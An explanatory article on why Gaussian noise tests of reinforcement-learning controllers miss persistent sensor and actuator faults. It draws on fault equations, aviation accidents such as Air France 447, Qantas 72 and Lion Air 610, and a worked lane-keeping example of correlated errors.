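# Lasting faults and Gaussian noise in reinforcement learning for robots, aircraft and spacecraft

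## What is Gaussian noise testing in reinforcement learning, and why is it so common?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A computer program acts on a system, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher later. Researchers have used it to train legged robots, robot hands and drones, among other things. Outside the simulator, the controller depends on sensors and motors that are never exact, so researchers like to test beforehand how well it copes with errors. They usually add small random numbers, called Gaussian noise because they are drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, to the controller's measurements or commands, and record how far performance drops as the noise increases.

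### The control loop

Several of the experiments below use HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. At each time step $t$, the simulator holds a *state* $s_t$, which consists of the positions, angles and speeds of the runner's body parts. The controller receives an *observation* $o_t$, which may be all or only part of the state. A *policy* $\pi$, here usually a neural network, turns the observation into an *action* $a_t$, a set of six joint torques. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, which for HalfCheetah is mostly forward speed. After a fixed number of steps, commonly 1,000, the *episode* ends and a new one starts.

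Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook form of this loop. The system follows a probability rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$, given the current state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

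where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. This is the *Markov property*, and a system that has it is a Markov decision process. For example, ignoring wind, a thrown ball's next position depends on its current position and velocity, so the state has to contain both. A policy that receives the full state needs no memory, so many of the networks in this literature have none and map the latest observation straight to an action. If the observation leaves out something that matters, the problem is *partially observable*, and past observations carry information that the latest one lacks.

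A policy can earn a high reward and still fall over now and then, and on real hardware a fall may break the robot. Safe reinforcement learning usually handles this with a *constrained* Markov decision process. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and the learner solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

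where $d$ is the budget. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, ran two standard solvers of this problem on simulated legged robots, with a cost of 1 for every fall and a budget of 0.05. Since a fall ends the episode, that budget permits one fall in twenty episodes. Both solvers kept to it on HalfCheetah. On a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, the solver called constrained policy optimisation ended at a cost of 0.96 per episode, which means that it fell nearly every time. So the budget is something the learner aims at, and here it missed by a wide margin without any broken part or added noise.

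### Noise on the observation and noise on the action

In an observation-noise test the policy receives

$$\tilde{s}_t = s_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

while the physics carries on from the true state $s_t$. The symbol $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ stands for a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$: about 68% of draws lie within $\sigma$ of zero and about 95% within $2\sigma$. An action-noise test leaves the observation alone and disturbs the command:

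$$\tilde{a}_t = \mathrm{clip}(a_t + \varepsilon_t,\, -1,\, 1).$$

Clipping moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit, so the noise on a command already at a limit no longer averages zero. If the policy commands full torque, $a_t = 1$, the noise can only lower the command, and the average error becomes $-\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $-0.4\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, this average loss is only 4% of full torque.

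The symbol $\varepsilon_t$ stands for an error that is assumed to be Gaussian and drawn independently at each time step. The Gaussian distribution is written in the formula, but the independent draws tend to appear only in the code, which calls the random number generator inside the time loop. If the code called it only once, at the start of the episode, the same distribution would produce a constant offset, which is a very different problem for the policy.

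Learning algorithms also add their own noise, known as *exploration noise*, to test during training whether another action would work better. In the experiments of Daneshmand and colleagues, the policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the training program samples each action from the Gaussian they define. The learner records which action it sampled and uses that action's probability to compute its next update. Action noise involves the same arithmetic, but it enters after the policy has issued its command, so the learner has no record of what the motors received. An engineer can also switch off exploration noise after training by always taking the mean action, but this does not remove noise in the motors.

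### Why Gaussian?

The statistical argument is the central limit theorem. If an error is the sum of many small independent contributions, none of which dominates, its distribution approaches a Gaussian, almost regardless of how the individual contributions are distributed. Electronic noise in a sensor fits this description well because it comes from the thermal motion of an enormous number of charge carriers. That motion changes far faster than any robot reads its sensors, so the errors in successive readings are also nearly independent, although a smoothing filter inside the sensor will correlate neighbouring readings somewhat. The standard test is therefore a good model of this part of a sensor's error, and an engineer can estimate $\sigma$ from a short recording with the sensor at rest.

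Control engineering also grew up with the assumption. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates the state of a linear system from noisy measurements. At each step it makes a prediction $\hat{x}^-$ from its model and then corrects it by a fraction of the difference between the measurement $y$ and the prediction. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly,

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\,(y - \hat{x}^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R},$$

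where $P$ is the variance of the prediction error and $R$ the variance of the measurement noise. A poor sensor has a large $R$, so $K$ is small and the estimate stays close to the model's prediction. With zero-mean Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control adds a quadratic cost to the same setting and gets a similarly tidy answer: the best controller is a Kalman filter followed by the feedback law that would have been best without any noise.

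These results depend more on the errors being independent over time than on their being Gaussian. The Kalman filter is still the best *linear* estimator when the errors aren't Gaussian, but it loses this property when they are correlated over time, unless the engineer extends the model to describe how they evolve.

Convenience probably explains more of current practice than the theorems do. The test takes one line of code, runs on any simulator, and requires no knowledge of which component might fail or how. It has one parameter, $\sigma$, so a sweep gives a single curve per method, and researchers can rank the methods by comparing the curves. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a procedure for evaluating finished policies, states that it injects noise to imitate deployment without building a new physics simulator.

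With independent action noise, the problem remains a Markov decision process and the standard algorithms still apply, because averaging over the noise turns $p(s' \mid s, a)$ into a somewhat more random rule of the same form. Wibowo and colleagues accordingly classify action noise as a change in the system's dynamics.

### Two noise tests in detail

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a careful example of the standard procedure. Its method gives a policy extra reward for movements that are easy to predict from earlier ones, in the hope that a steady, repetitive gait will react less to small irrelevant variations. The researchers trained it and several competing methods on eight simulated tasks for a million steps each, then froze the policies and added noise that was absent from training. Observation noise ran from $\sigma = 0.02$ to $0.1$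 in steps of 0.02. Each method had 20 independent training runs per task and 30 test episodes per run. To average across tasks, the researchers scaled the scores by the best method's score on each task. Their method had the highest average under observation noise. It also did best under action noise, where they clipped the noisy commands to $[-1, 1]$ because the simulator requires it.

That is decent evidence that predictable policies tolerate jitter. You and colleagues also tested policies with the mass of the robot's body multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 1.75 for the whole evaluation. They claim an advantage only for small changes in mass. A changed mass is different from a broken sensor, but it is also a lasting disturbance, and the noise curves would have been a poor predictor of the result. This is perhaps unsurprising, because they describe their method as a push towards open-loop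 behaviour, meaning motion that does not respond to feedback, and a controller needs feedback to adjust to a lasting change.

The action-noise sweep in *SafeExplorer* looks similar but measures something different, because Daneshmand and colleagues retrained the policy at each noise level. The method trains a walking policy alongside a separate recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. They added Gaussian noise to every action on HalfCheetah, including the recovery controller's actions. The rewards below come from the last tenth of training, and the falls are totals over all 8 million training steps. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

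| Action noise $\sigma$ | Reward | Falls during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4609 ± 1062 | 164 ± 211 |
| 0.05 | 4212 ± 587 | 182 ± 267 |
| 0.10 | 2813 ± 981 | 388 ± 329 |

At $\sigma = 0.05$, reward and falls change little. At $\sigma = 0.10$, the reward is 39% lower, a larger drop than variation between runs can explain. Falls more than double, but they vary so much between runs that the increase could be chance. The researchers also tried $\sigma = 0.20$, where the reward fell to 1863 and falls rose to 1659, but they left this result out of their table because they considered it outside the range in which the method is meant to work.

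The policy in this sweep was trained with the noise, so the results show whether the method can still learn despite it. You et al. tested whether an already trained policy keeps working when noise is added. Both results are called robustness, but they measure different things, so comparing the numbers directly is misleading.

### How far the results reach

The same $\sigma$ can also have very different effects depending on where the noise enters. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments with built-in disturbances, includes results on HalfCheetah for proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm, after training without noise. Wibowo and colleagues' table of these results gives a score of 5751 without noise, 3790 with action noise of 0.10, and 901 with observation noise of 0.10, a loss of 84%. They warn that this does not prove sensors matter more than motors,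 since equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances. For example, an error of 0.10 in a joint angle is hardly comparable to an error of 0.10 in a torque command.

Researchers often draw broader conclusions than such tests support. In *Quantification before Selection*, Xu, Ma and Li (2022) noted that noisy sensors and actuators make it hard to move policies from simulation to real robots. They tested their own policies with Gaussian noise of up to $\sigma = 1.0$ on velocity readings and up to 0.4 on actions. They suggested that the policies may be useful where measurements are "inaccurate or corrupted", which covers much more than fresh noise at every step.

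Four years later the procedure is much the same. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) applies it to a robot that fits cylindrical parts together, using the same $\sigma$ for all twelve numbers in the robot's state. Over the last 400 of 2,000 episodes, the success rate was 98.7% without noise, 97.4% at $\sigma = 0.02$, 62.0% at 0.1 and 32.8% at 0.2. The paper presents these results as proof of robustness and of good transfer to the real world. The small drop at $\sigma = 0.02$ does show that the robot tolerates slight jitter. The rest of the claim is open to a general objection from Wibowo and colleagues, that evidence of robustness extends only to the changes researchers tested. These tests used only zero-mean noise.

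*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tests a robot hand that joins two objects, with two kinds of error in its estimates of where the objects are. The first is zero-mean Gaussian noise. The second is the same noise plus a constant shift that lasts for the whole episode, as a misaligned camera might cause. Performance stayed above 60% under noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm, three times the level in training. On a syringe task with large constant shifts, the policy did worse than one that received no position estimates and worked only from the hand's sense of its own joints. An ordinary noise curve is measured with errors that change at each step, so it doesn't show what happens when the error stays the same.

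## How do sensors and actuators fail in practice?

A *fault* is any departure of a sensor, actuator or other component from its specified behaviour. An actuator is a part that carries out commands, such as a motor, a valve or the hydraulic cylinder that moves a rudder. A *persistent* fault keeps its form over many time steps. One of the simplest faults is a *bias*, a constant error like the shift from a misaligned camera. Most of the common faults have short equations that are only slightly harder to program than Gaussian noise.

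### Sensor faults

Let $x_t$ be the true value of some quantity and $y_t$ the sensor's reading of it. A healthy sensor gives $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise. Each fault below changes that equation at some time $t_f$.

| Fault | Reading after $t_f$ | A physical cause | Error over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | $y_t = x_t + b + \varepsilon_t$ | Bent mount, wrong calibration | Constant |
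| Drift | $y_t = x_t + b_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta_t$ | Gyroscope changing temperature | Wanders slowly |
| Wrong scale | $y_t = k\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$ | Worn tyre on a wheel that measures speed | Proportional to the true value |
| Frozen reading | $y_t = x_{t_f} + \varepsilon_t$ | Ice holding a vane in place | Zero at first, then grows as the system moves |
| Dropout | No usable $y_t$ at some steps | Loose connector, glare in a camera | Depends on what the software substitutes |
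| Delay | $y_t = x_{t-d} + \varepsilon_t$ | Overloaded data link | Largest when the quantity changes fast |
| Spikes | $y_t = x_t + z_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $z_t = 0$ at most steps | Electrical interference, digital error | Brief and large |

The equation for drift is a *random walk*. The increments $\eta_t$ are small independent draws, usually Gaussian with standard deviation $q$, and the offset is their running total. After $n$ steps the offset has a standard deviation of $q\sqrt{n}$. With $q = 0.001$ degrees per second, a gyroscope would typically be wrong by about 0.1 degrees per second after 10,000 steps, though its error hardly changes from one step to the next. Gaussian draws alone can therefore produce a persistent fault if the program adds them up instead of discarding each one after use. Real offsets seldom grow without limit, so many simulators pull $b_t$ slightly back towards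 zero at each step.

A frozen reading is hard to detect because it starts out correct. For example, ice can jam the small vanes that turn with the airflow to measure an airliner's *angle of attack*, the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. According to *Measuring the Angle of Attack* (2024), an aircraft can fly for a long time with an iced-up vane before anyone notices the error. If the aircraft then changes speed or altitude, the old reading can leave it without envelope protection, the software that prevents stalls.

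The effect of dropout depends largely on how the programmer chose to fill in missing readings. If the software repeats the last good value, the policy receives a frozen reading until the signal returns. If it substitutes zero, the policy may receive a plausible but false joint angle. When a reading is delayed by $\tau$ seconds, its error is about $\tau$ times the rate of change of the measured quantity. For a robot's knee turning at 5 radians per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds gives an error of 0.1 radians, or nearly six degrees, while the same delay causes no error if the knee is still.

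### Actuator faults

For actuators, let $a_t$ be the command and $u_t$ what the actuator actually delivers. One equation covers a surprising number of faults:

$$u_t = s\,a_t + \delta.$$

A healthy actuator has $s = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. If $s$ lies between 0 and 1, engineers call this *loss of effectiveness*: a chipped propeller or an overheated motor still responds, but delivers only a fraction of the command. A cut wire causes total loss, with $s = 0$ and $\delta = 0$. If a spacecraft thruster's valve jams open, the thruster keeps pushing when the command is zero, so $\delta$ is positive. A valve jammed fully open has $s = 0$ and $\delta$ equal to the maximum thrust. A leaking valve that still responds to commands has $s$ near 1 and a small positive $\delta$. A spacecraft-thruster study discussed later uses this form.

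A *stuck actuator*, such as a rudder that has seized at ten degrees, has $s = 0$ and $\delta$ equal to the position where it seized. The physical meaning of $s = 0$, and so its effect on a walking robot, depends on whether the policy commands torques or positions. Zero torque leaves a joint swinging freely, while a position command of zero holds it rigidly at the zero angle.

Two other faults don't fit the equation because the output also depends on the previous output. A *rate limit* restricts how far an actuator can move in one step:

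$$u_t = u_{t-1} + \mathrm{clip}(a_t - u_{t-1},\, -r,\, r).$$

Every real actuator has a limit on how fast it can move, and low hydraulic pressure can lower that limit. If an actuator can move by at most $r = 0.1$ per time step, a change of command from $-1$ to $1$ takes twenty steps to complete. The actuator still follows changes of 0.1 or less per step exactly.

*Backlash* is free play in worn gears. If the play extends a distance $\beta$ to either side,

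$$u_t = \mathrm{clip}(u_{t-1},\, a_t - \beta,\, a_t + \beta).$$

When the command reverses direction, the output stays still until the command has moved $2\beta$, enough to take up the slack. The effect is worse for a robot that has to make constant small reversals to keep its balance than for one that moves steadily in one direction.

### How faults begin and how they end

Engineers also classify faults by how they develop over time. An *abrupt* fault appears at full strength within a step or two, as when a wire breaks. A *gradual* fault grows, as when a bearing loses its lubricant. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes. A typical cause is a cracked solder joint that opens only when the board vibrates.

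These terms describe a fault's timing, and each can be combined with any of the equations above. For example, a motor can lose half its torque in an instant or over a year. Abrupt faults are often the most violent, but they leave a clear jump in the data. Gradual faults may stay below an alarm threshold for a long time. Intermittent faults can disappear during every workshop test and return in flight. To simulate any of these faults, a researcher needs an equation for its effect and a rule for when it begins and ends. A later section treats that timing as a random process.

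### Errors that depend on the command

Lasting is one of two properties that separate these faults from the noise in a standard test. The other is structure: the error depends on what the system is doing. With loss of effectiveness, the error in the delivered command is

$$u_t - a_t = -(1 - s)\,a_t.$$

The error is zero when the command is zero, grows with the size of the command, and always opposes it. If a motor has lost half its torque ($s = 0.5$), the fault causes no error while the robot is at rest on a test bench. A gentle command of 0.1 falls short by 0.05. A command for full torque, perhaps to catch a fall, falls short by 0.5 and will do so again at the next step. Gaussian action noise, by contrast, has the same standard deviation whether the robot is at rest or in the middle of a jump.

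Suppose, for example, that a drone needs half its maximum thrust to hover, and a weak battery reduces the thrust of all its motors by 30%. The controller can still hover by raising its command from 0.50 to 0.71, and an observer would see nothing unusual. But the maximum thrust has fallen from 2 times the drone's weight to 1.4 times. The strongest upward acceleration it can use to stop a descent has therefore fallen from 1 g to 0.4 g, and a test that consists mostly of calm hovering would miss this.

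Adding larger noise doesn't reproduce the effect, because the noise is unrelated to the manoeuvre. An evaluator could scale the noise with the command so that large errors occur when commands are large, but half of those errors would increase the motor's output instead of reducing it.

### One cause, several wrong readings

The weak battery also affects all the motors at once, which engineers call a *common-cause* fault. A damaged cable harness can similarly affect all the sensors that share it, and ice can block every airspeed probe on an aircraft within seconds.

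Safety-critical systems usually protect themselves with several copies of each important sensor. Suppose sensor $i$ out of three gives

$$y_{i,t} = x_t + c_t + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is separate for each sensor and $c_t$ is an error they share. Averaging the three readings reduces the standard deviation of the separate noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$. It leaves $c_t$ exactly as it was.

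Voting has the same weakness. Many aircraft systems use the median, the middle of three readings, because a single faulty sensor can't change it much. If the true airspeed is 275 knots and one blocked probe reads 100, the median still comes from a healthy probe. But if ice blocks two probes and they read 100 and 105, the median is 105, and a monitor that rejects the reading furthest from the others would reject the only correct one.

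Aviation authorities regard consistent errors across air data sensors as an open problem. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set up a research project with Airbus and TU Delft after several safety events in which two or more air data readings could be wrong in a consistent way and escape the usual cross-checks. *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* (Goupil, 2026), a document for that project, lists probe contamination, severe fuselage damage and damage during maintenance as possible causes. *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* (Porcescu, 2026) adds volcanic ash, bird strikes, blocked drains and manufacturing defects. FlightGlobal reported that insect nests had also blocked the pressure systems of several aircraft, a particular worry for those that airlines had parked during the pandemic.

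Porcescu's remedy is to estimate airspeed and angle of attack from the aircraft's equations of motion, separately for each of three sensor channels, and then take the median of the estimates. This adds a different kind of information, whereas more probes of the same design would have added little in the same icy cloud. In Airbus's simulator, the method recovered the true values even with faults on all the physical sensors. The principle is sound, but this is a simulator result for one type of aircraft.

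Most noise tests in reinforcement learning set the shared error $c_t$ to zero, because the usual code makes a separate random draw for every element of the observation. A policy that reads the same quantity from several places will therefore look safer in such a test than it is.

### Three recorded sensor faults in flight

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft calculates its airspeed from pressure readings taken through these forward-facing tubes. The airspeed displayed on the captain's side fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and within a minute the pilot's nose-up commands had taken the aircraft outside its safe flight range. It stalled and hit the ocean a little under four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228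 people on board died.

The left display showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right display for at most 61 seconds. In a simulation, this would be a common-cause fault that lasted about a minute or less and ended well before the crash. The iced probes started the emergency, but how the crew and the aircraft's systems responded mattered just as much.

Thirteen earlier episodes on the A330 and the related A340 show more about how this fault behaves. The recorded speeds sometimes dropped briefly and intermittently, and sometimes dropped and then stayed level for a while. The longest uninterrupted period of invalid speed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. In two episodes, an autopilot came back on while two of the speeds agreed but were both wrong. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe flight range, so the fault was evidently survivable.

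The A330's computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without a valid angle of attack the stall warning stops. This happened on flight 447 deep in the stall. The warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. At least twice he apparently responded to its return by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again. The dropout came from a design rule rather than a broken part, but it was far from random, because it depended on the aircraft's state and coincided with the wrong action.

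On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet west of Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send false values. These units compute quantities such as speed, altitude and angle of attack for the aircraft's other computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (*In-flight upset*, 2011) concluded that the faulty unit had intermittently labelled the value of one quantity as another.

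The first recorded spike in angle of attack went from 2.1° to 50.625° and back to 2.1° in three successive readings, one second apart. Later spikes repeatedly reached exactly 50.625°, and two other values, 16.875° and 5.625°, also recurred. The ATSB found such spikes over a period of almost 51 minutes, until just before landing. The total number of spikes is unknown because the recorder stored only one of the sixteen readings that the unit sent each second.

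To guard against spikes, the flight control computers, which normally averaged two angle-of-attack values, used a stored value for 1.2 seconds if either one differed too much from the other readings. This worked for a single spike but could fail if another arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, which happened about two minutes into the fault. The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw most people without seat belts to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

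A Gaussian noise test would have been a poor way to find this flaw. Noise large enough to make jumps of nearly 50° likely would make the whole signal useless, and the jumps would still not cluster at particular values or occur 1.2 seconds apart. In fairness to the designers, the ATSB counted only three occurrences of the fault in over 128 million hours of operation. The unit's manufacturer had not considered it in its own safety analysis, so a test that samples only from known faults would have missed it too.

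The same unit also had a mix of faults. Its reported groundspeed drifted from the true value to 1,000 knots, then stayed there except for occasional spikes. The unit correctly marked its motion data as invalid but sent most of the false angle-of-attack values as valid.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, had the simplest fault of the three. Mechanics had installed a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October 2018. On the next flight, the left and right sensors' readings differed by 21° from shortly after the take-off roll began. Indonesian investigators took this immediate difference as a sign that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the sensor (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, quoted in Bellamy, 2019). That crew landed safely. On flight 610 the next day, the difference was again about 21° and lasted until the end of the recording, according to the aviation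 site Code7700.

The error was the same size on two flights, so it was a bias in the strict sense, and a simple equation can describe it. FlightGlobal reported from the investigation that it set off the stick shaker, which warns pilots of a stall, and triggered the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The version on this aircraft relied on one sensor at a time, so it could not check the false reading against a second one. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

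Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault during the take-off roll. It would not have shown which sensor was wrong, because with only two readings there is no majority. Switching the software off after a large disagreement would still have helped, because flying without it was much less dangerous than acting on a false reading.

### Worn wheels in space and on Mars

NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009 to search for planets around other stars, is a well-documented case of actuator faults. It pointed itself with four reaction wheels, which are heavy flywheels driven by motors. When a motor speeds up its wheel in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. Three wheels are enough to control all three axes of rotation, so Kepler had one spare.

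One wheel failed in July 2012. In January 2013, engineers saw raised friction in another and rested the wheels for ten days, hoping the lubricant would spread out again. The friction persisted, and that wheel failed in May. In August, NASA gave up trying to restore it. The second wheel was degraded for months before it failed permanently.

With two wheels left, Kepler could no longer hold its original target steadily. From 2014, engineers kept the mission going by balancing the spacecraft against the pressure of sunlight and correcting the remaining slow roll with thrusters. It ended when the fuel ran out in 2018. A fault can last half a minute, like an aircraft's wrong airspeed reading, or five years, like a spacecraft's dead wheel, so anyone designing a realistic test has to choose a fault's duration as carefully as its size.

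Spirit, one of the two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004, had a similar failure on the ground. By the middle of that year, its right front wheel was drawing two to three times as much current as the others, a sign of growing resistance in the drive. The wheel stopped turning in March 2006. The operators then drove the rover backwards on its five working wheels, dragging the failed one.

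In the equation for actuator faults, the drive motor had $s = 0$, but on the ground the dead wheel also resisted motion and pulled the rover to one side, by an amount that depended on the soil and the slope. A simulator that sets the torque to zero but lets the wheel roll freely would make this fault look easier to handle than it was. Spirit's operators could also stop and think for a day. *Reinforcement Learning for Fail-Operational Systems with Disentangled Dual-Skill Variables* (Kim and Kim, 2025) points out that stopping can be dangerous for a vehicle on a highway, which may have to keep driving with the fault.

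### Where the errors really are close to Gaussian

Kepler's measurements of starlight contain nearly Gaussian noise because light arrives as individual photons, and the number that reaches the detector during an exposure varies by chance. When the expected count is 10,000 photons, the standard deviation is 100 and the distribution is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian. The variation is also independent from one exposure to the next. After the wheel failures, however, the spacecraft rolled slowly, which moved stars across pixels that differ slightly in sensitivity. Thrusters corrected the roll about every six hours, so the measured brightness also contained a repeating pattern. Researchers had to remove this pattern before they could treat the remaining variation as noise.

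Gyroscope errors show a similar division between independent noise and drift. To measure them, an engineer records the output of a motionless gyroscope, divides the recording into blocks of length $\tau$ and compares the averages of neighbouring blocks. If the errors are independent, the difference between averages shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. Recordings from the small gyroscopes in drones and phones typically follow this rule over short blocks. Over longer blocks, often somewhere between several seconds and several minutes, the difference stops shrinking and then grows because of drift. A ten-second recording can therefore give an excellent estimate of $\sigma$ but almost no information about drift.

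Even on Qantas 72, the faulty unit's air data appeared correct between the spikes, so a little independent noise would have been a reasonable model of the sensor during those periods.

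## Why does independent noise average out when a persistent fault does not?

Suppose that a small vehicle has to stay in the middle of a lane. Its distance from the centre at step $t$ is $x_t$, and its sensor has an error $e_t$, so the controller receives the reading $x_t + e_t$. At each step the controller moves the vehicle back by a tenth of that reading:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,(x_t + e_t) = 0.9\,x_t - 0.1\,e_t.$$

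With a perfect sensor, the vehicle would get 10% closer to the centre at every step. The simulator adds a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the sensor reading. It either draws a new error at every step, or draws one value $b$ at the start of the episode and keeps it, which makes the error a bias.

If the error is new at each step, a reading that is too high by $\sigma$ moves the vehicle $0.1\sigma$ too far to the left. The next error is as likely to push it right as left, and the controller removes a tenth of any displacement at each step, so the pushes mostly cancel. The vehicle's position settles to a standard deviation of $0.23\sigma$. With a bias, every push goes the same way until the vehicle nears $x = -b$, where its reading is zero. It covers 90% of that distance in 22 steps and then stays near that point, so across many episodes its position has a standard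 deviation of $\sigma$.

The difference in safety is much larger. Suppose the edge of the lane is a distance $\sigma$ from the centre. With independent errors, the edge is 4.4 standard deviations away, so the vehicle is outside the lane in about 1.3 steps per 100,000, and the chance of any breach during a 1,000-step episode is at most 1.3%. With a bias, the magnitude of $b$ exceeds $\sigma$ in about 32% of episodes, and in those the vehicle leaves the lane and stays out.

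Someone who collected single sensor errors from many episodes and plotted a histogram would get the same bell curve in both cases.

### From independent noise to a bias in one formula

Many real errors lie between these two extremes. A simple way to produce them is

$$e_{t+1} = \chi\, e_t + \sqrt{1-\chi^2}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. The number $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one error and the next, and errors $n$ steps apart have correlation $\chi^n$. The square root keeps the standard deviation of $e_t$ at $\sigma$ whatever $\chi$ is. Setting $\chi = 0$ gives independent noise, and setting $\chi = 1$ keeps the first draw forever. *A framework for reinforcement learning with autocorrelated actions* (2020) uses noise of this kind to vary a learner's actions smoothly, and requires that its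 distribution be the same at every step.

To find the vehicle's spread, write $k = 0.1$ for the fraction it corrects and $r = 1 - k = 0.9$ for the fraction that remains. Applying the equation of motion repeatedly gives

$$x_t = -k\,(e_{t-1} + r\,e_{t-2} + r^2 e_{t-3} + \dots),$$

so the position is a weighted sum of past errors in which older errors count for less. Its variance contains one term for every pair of errors:

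$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = k^2\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j \ge 0} r^{\,i+j}\,\chi^{|i-j|}.$$

The terms with $i = j$ add up to $1/(1-r^2)$. The pairs that are $m$ steps apart add $2(r\chi)^m/(1-r^2)$, and summing this over all $m \ge 1$ gives $2r\chi/\big((1-r^2)(1-r\chi)\big)$. Putting both parts together,

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{k}{2-k}\,\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1+r\chi}{1-r\chi}.$$

The first factor is the variance under independent noise, and the second is the cost of correlation. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, derives the same expression for an estimate that a learning algorithm keeps updating from noisy observations. For the vehicle it gives these values, once the position has settled:

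| Correlation $\chi$ | Spread of position | Steps outside the lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | $0.23\sigma$ | 0.0013% |
| 0.9 | $0.71\sigma$ | 16% |
| 0.99 | $0.96\sigma$ | 30% |
| 1 (bias) | $\sigma$ | 32% |

The number of steps the vehicle spends outside the lane jumps more than ten-thousandfold in the second row, even though with $\chi = 0.9$ the correlation falls below one half within seven steps. This happens because the effect of an error takes about ten steps to fade under the controller, so errors that last about that long add up before the controller can remove them.

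Errors that last much longer can't make things much worse, because they never push the vehicle further out than a constant error of the same size would. Khodadadian notes that when errors persist only briefly compared with the averaging period, correlation multiplies the variance by roughly $(1+\chi)/(1-\chi)$. For $\chi = 0.99$, this formula gives a factor of 199, but the actual factor here is 17 and cannot exceed 19.

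A better filter would not remove the problem in general. Khodadadian also proves a lower limit on the error of any method that tracks a slowly changing quantity through correlated Gaussian noise. For a certain range of rates of change, the total squared error must grow with $\left(\frac{1+\chi}{1-\chi}\right)^{2/3}$, even if the method is given the exact correlation and all the observations in advance.

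Independent noise averages out better when the controller reacts less to each reading. If the controller corrects 1% of the reading per step, the spread under independent noise falls to $0.07\sigma$. The spread rises to $0.58\sigma$ at 50% and to $\sigma$ at 100%, where nothing averages out because the controller responds to each reading in full. Under a bias, the spread is $\sigma$ in every case. An engineer can therefore use a slower controller to reduce the effect of noise, though it will also recover more slowly from real disturbances and won't reduce the effect of a bias.

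The amount of independent noise needed to match a bias therefore also depends on the policy. To produce the same spread, the noise would have to be 4.4 times larger for the original controller and 14 times larger for the one that corrects 1%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to compare policies with a single noise level.

### Faults in the actuator

If the vehicle instead has a perfect sensor and a faulty actuator, the command is still $-0.1x_t$, but the actuator delivers a different movement. Independent action noise $n_t$ with standard deviation $s$ gives $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + n_t$, and the spread of $x_t$ is $s/\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or about $2.3s$.

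If a constant push of size $s$ replaces the noise, as from a steady wind or a leaking thruster, the vehicle settles where its own correction balances the push, so $0.1x = s$ and $x = 10s$. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) models a jammed-open thruster this way, by adding a random but constant amount of thrust to the command. The command still has its full effect, so feedback continues to limit the error.

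Constant errors in forecasting accumulate in the same way. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (Bach, 2026) studies a forecasting system, similar to those used for weather, that makes the same small error at each step and then partly corrects itself from observations. The total error grows until each correction balances the error added at that step. With the vehicle's numbers, the paper's formula also gives a total error ten times that of a single step.

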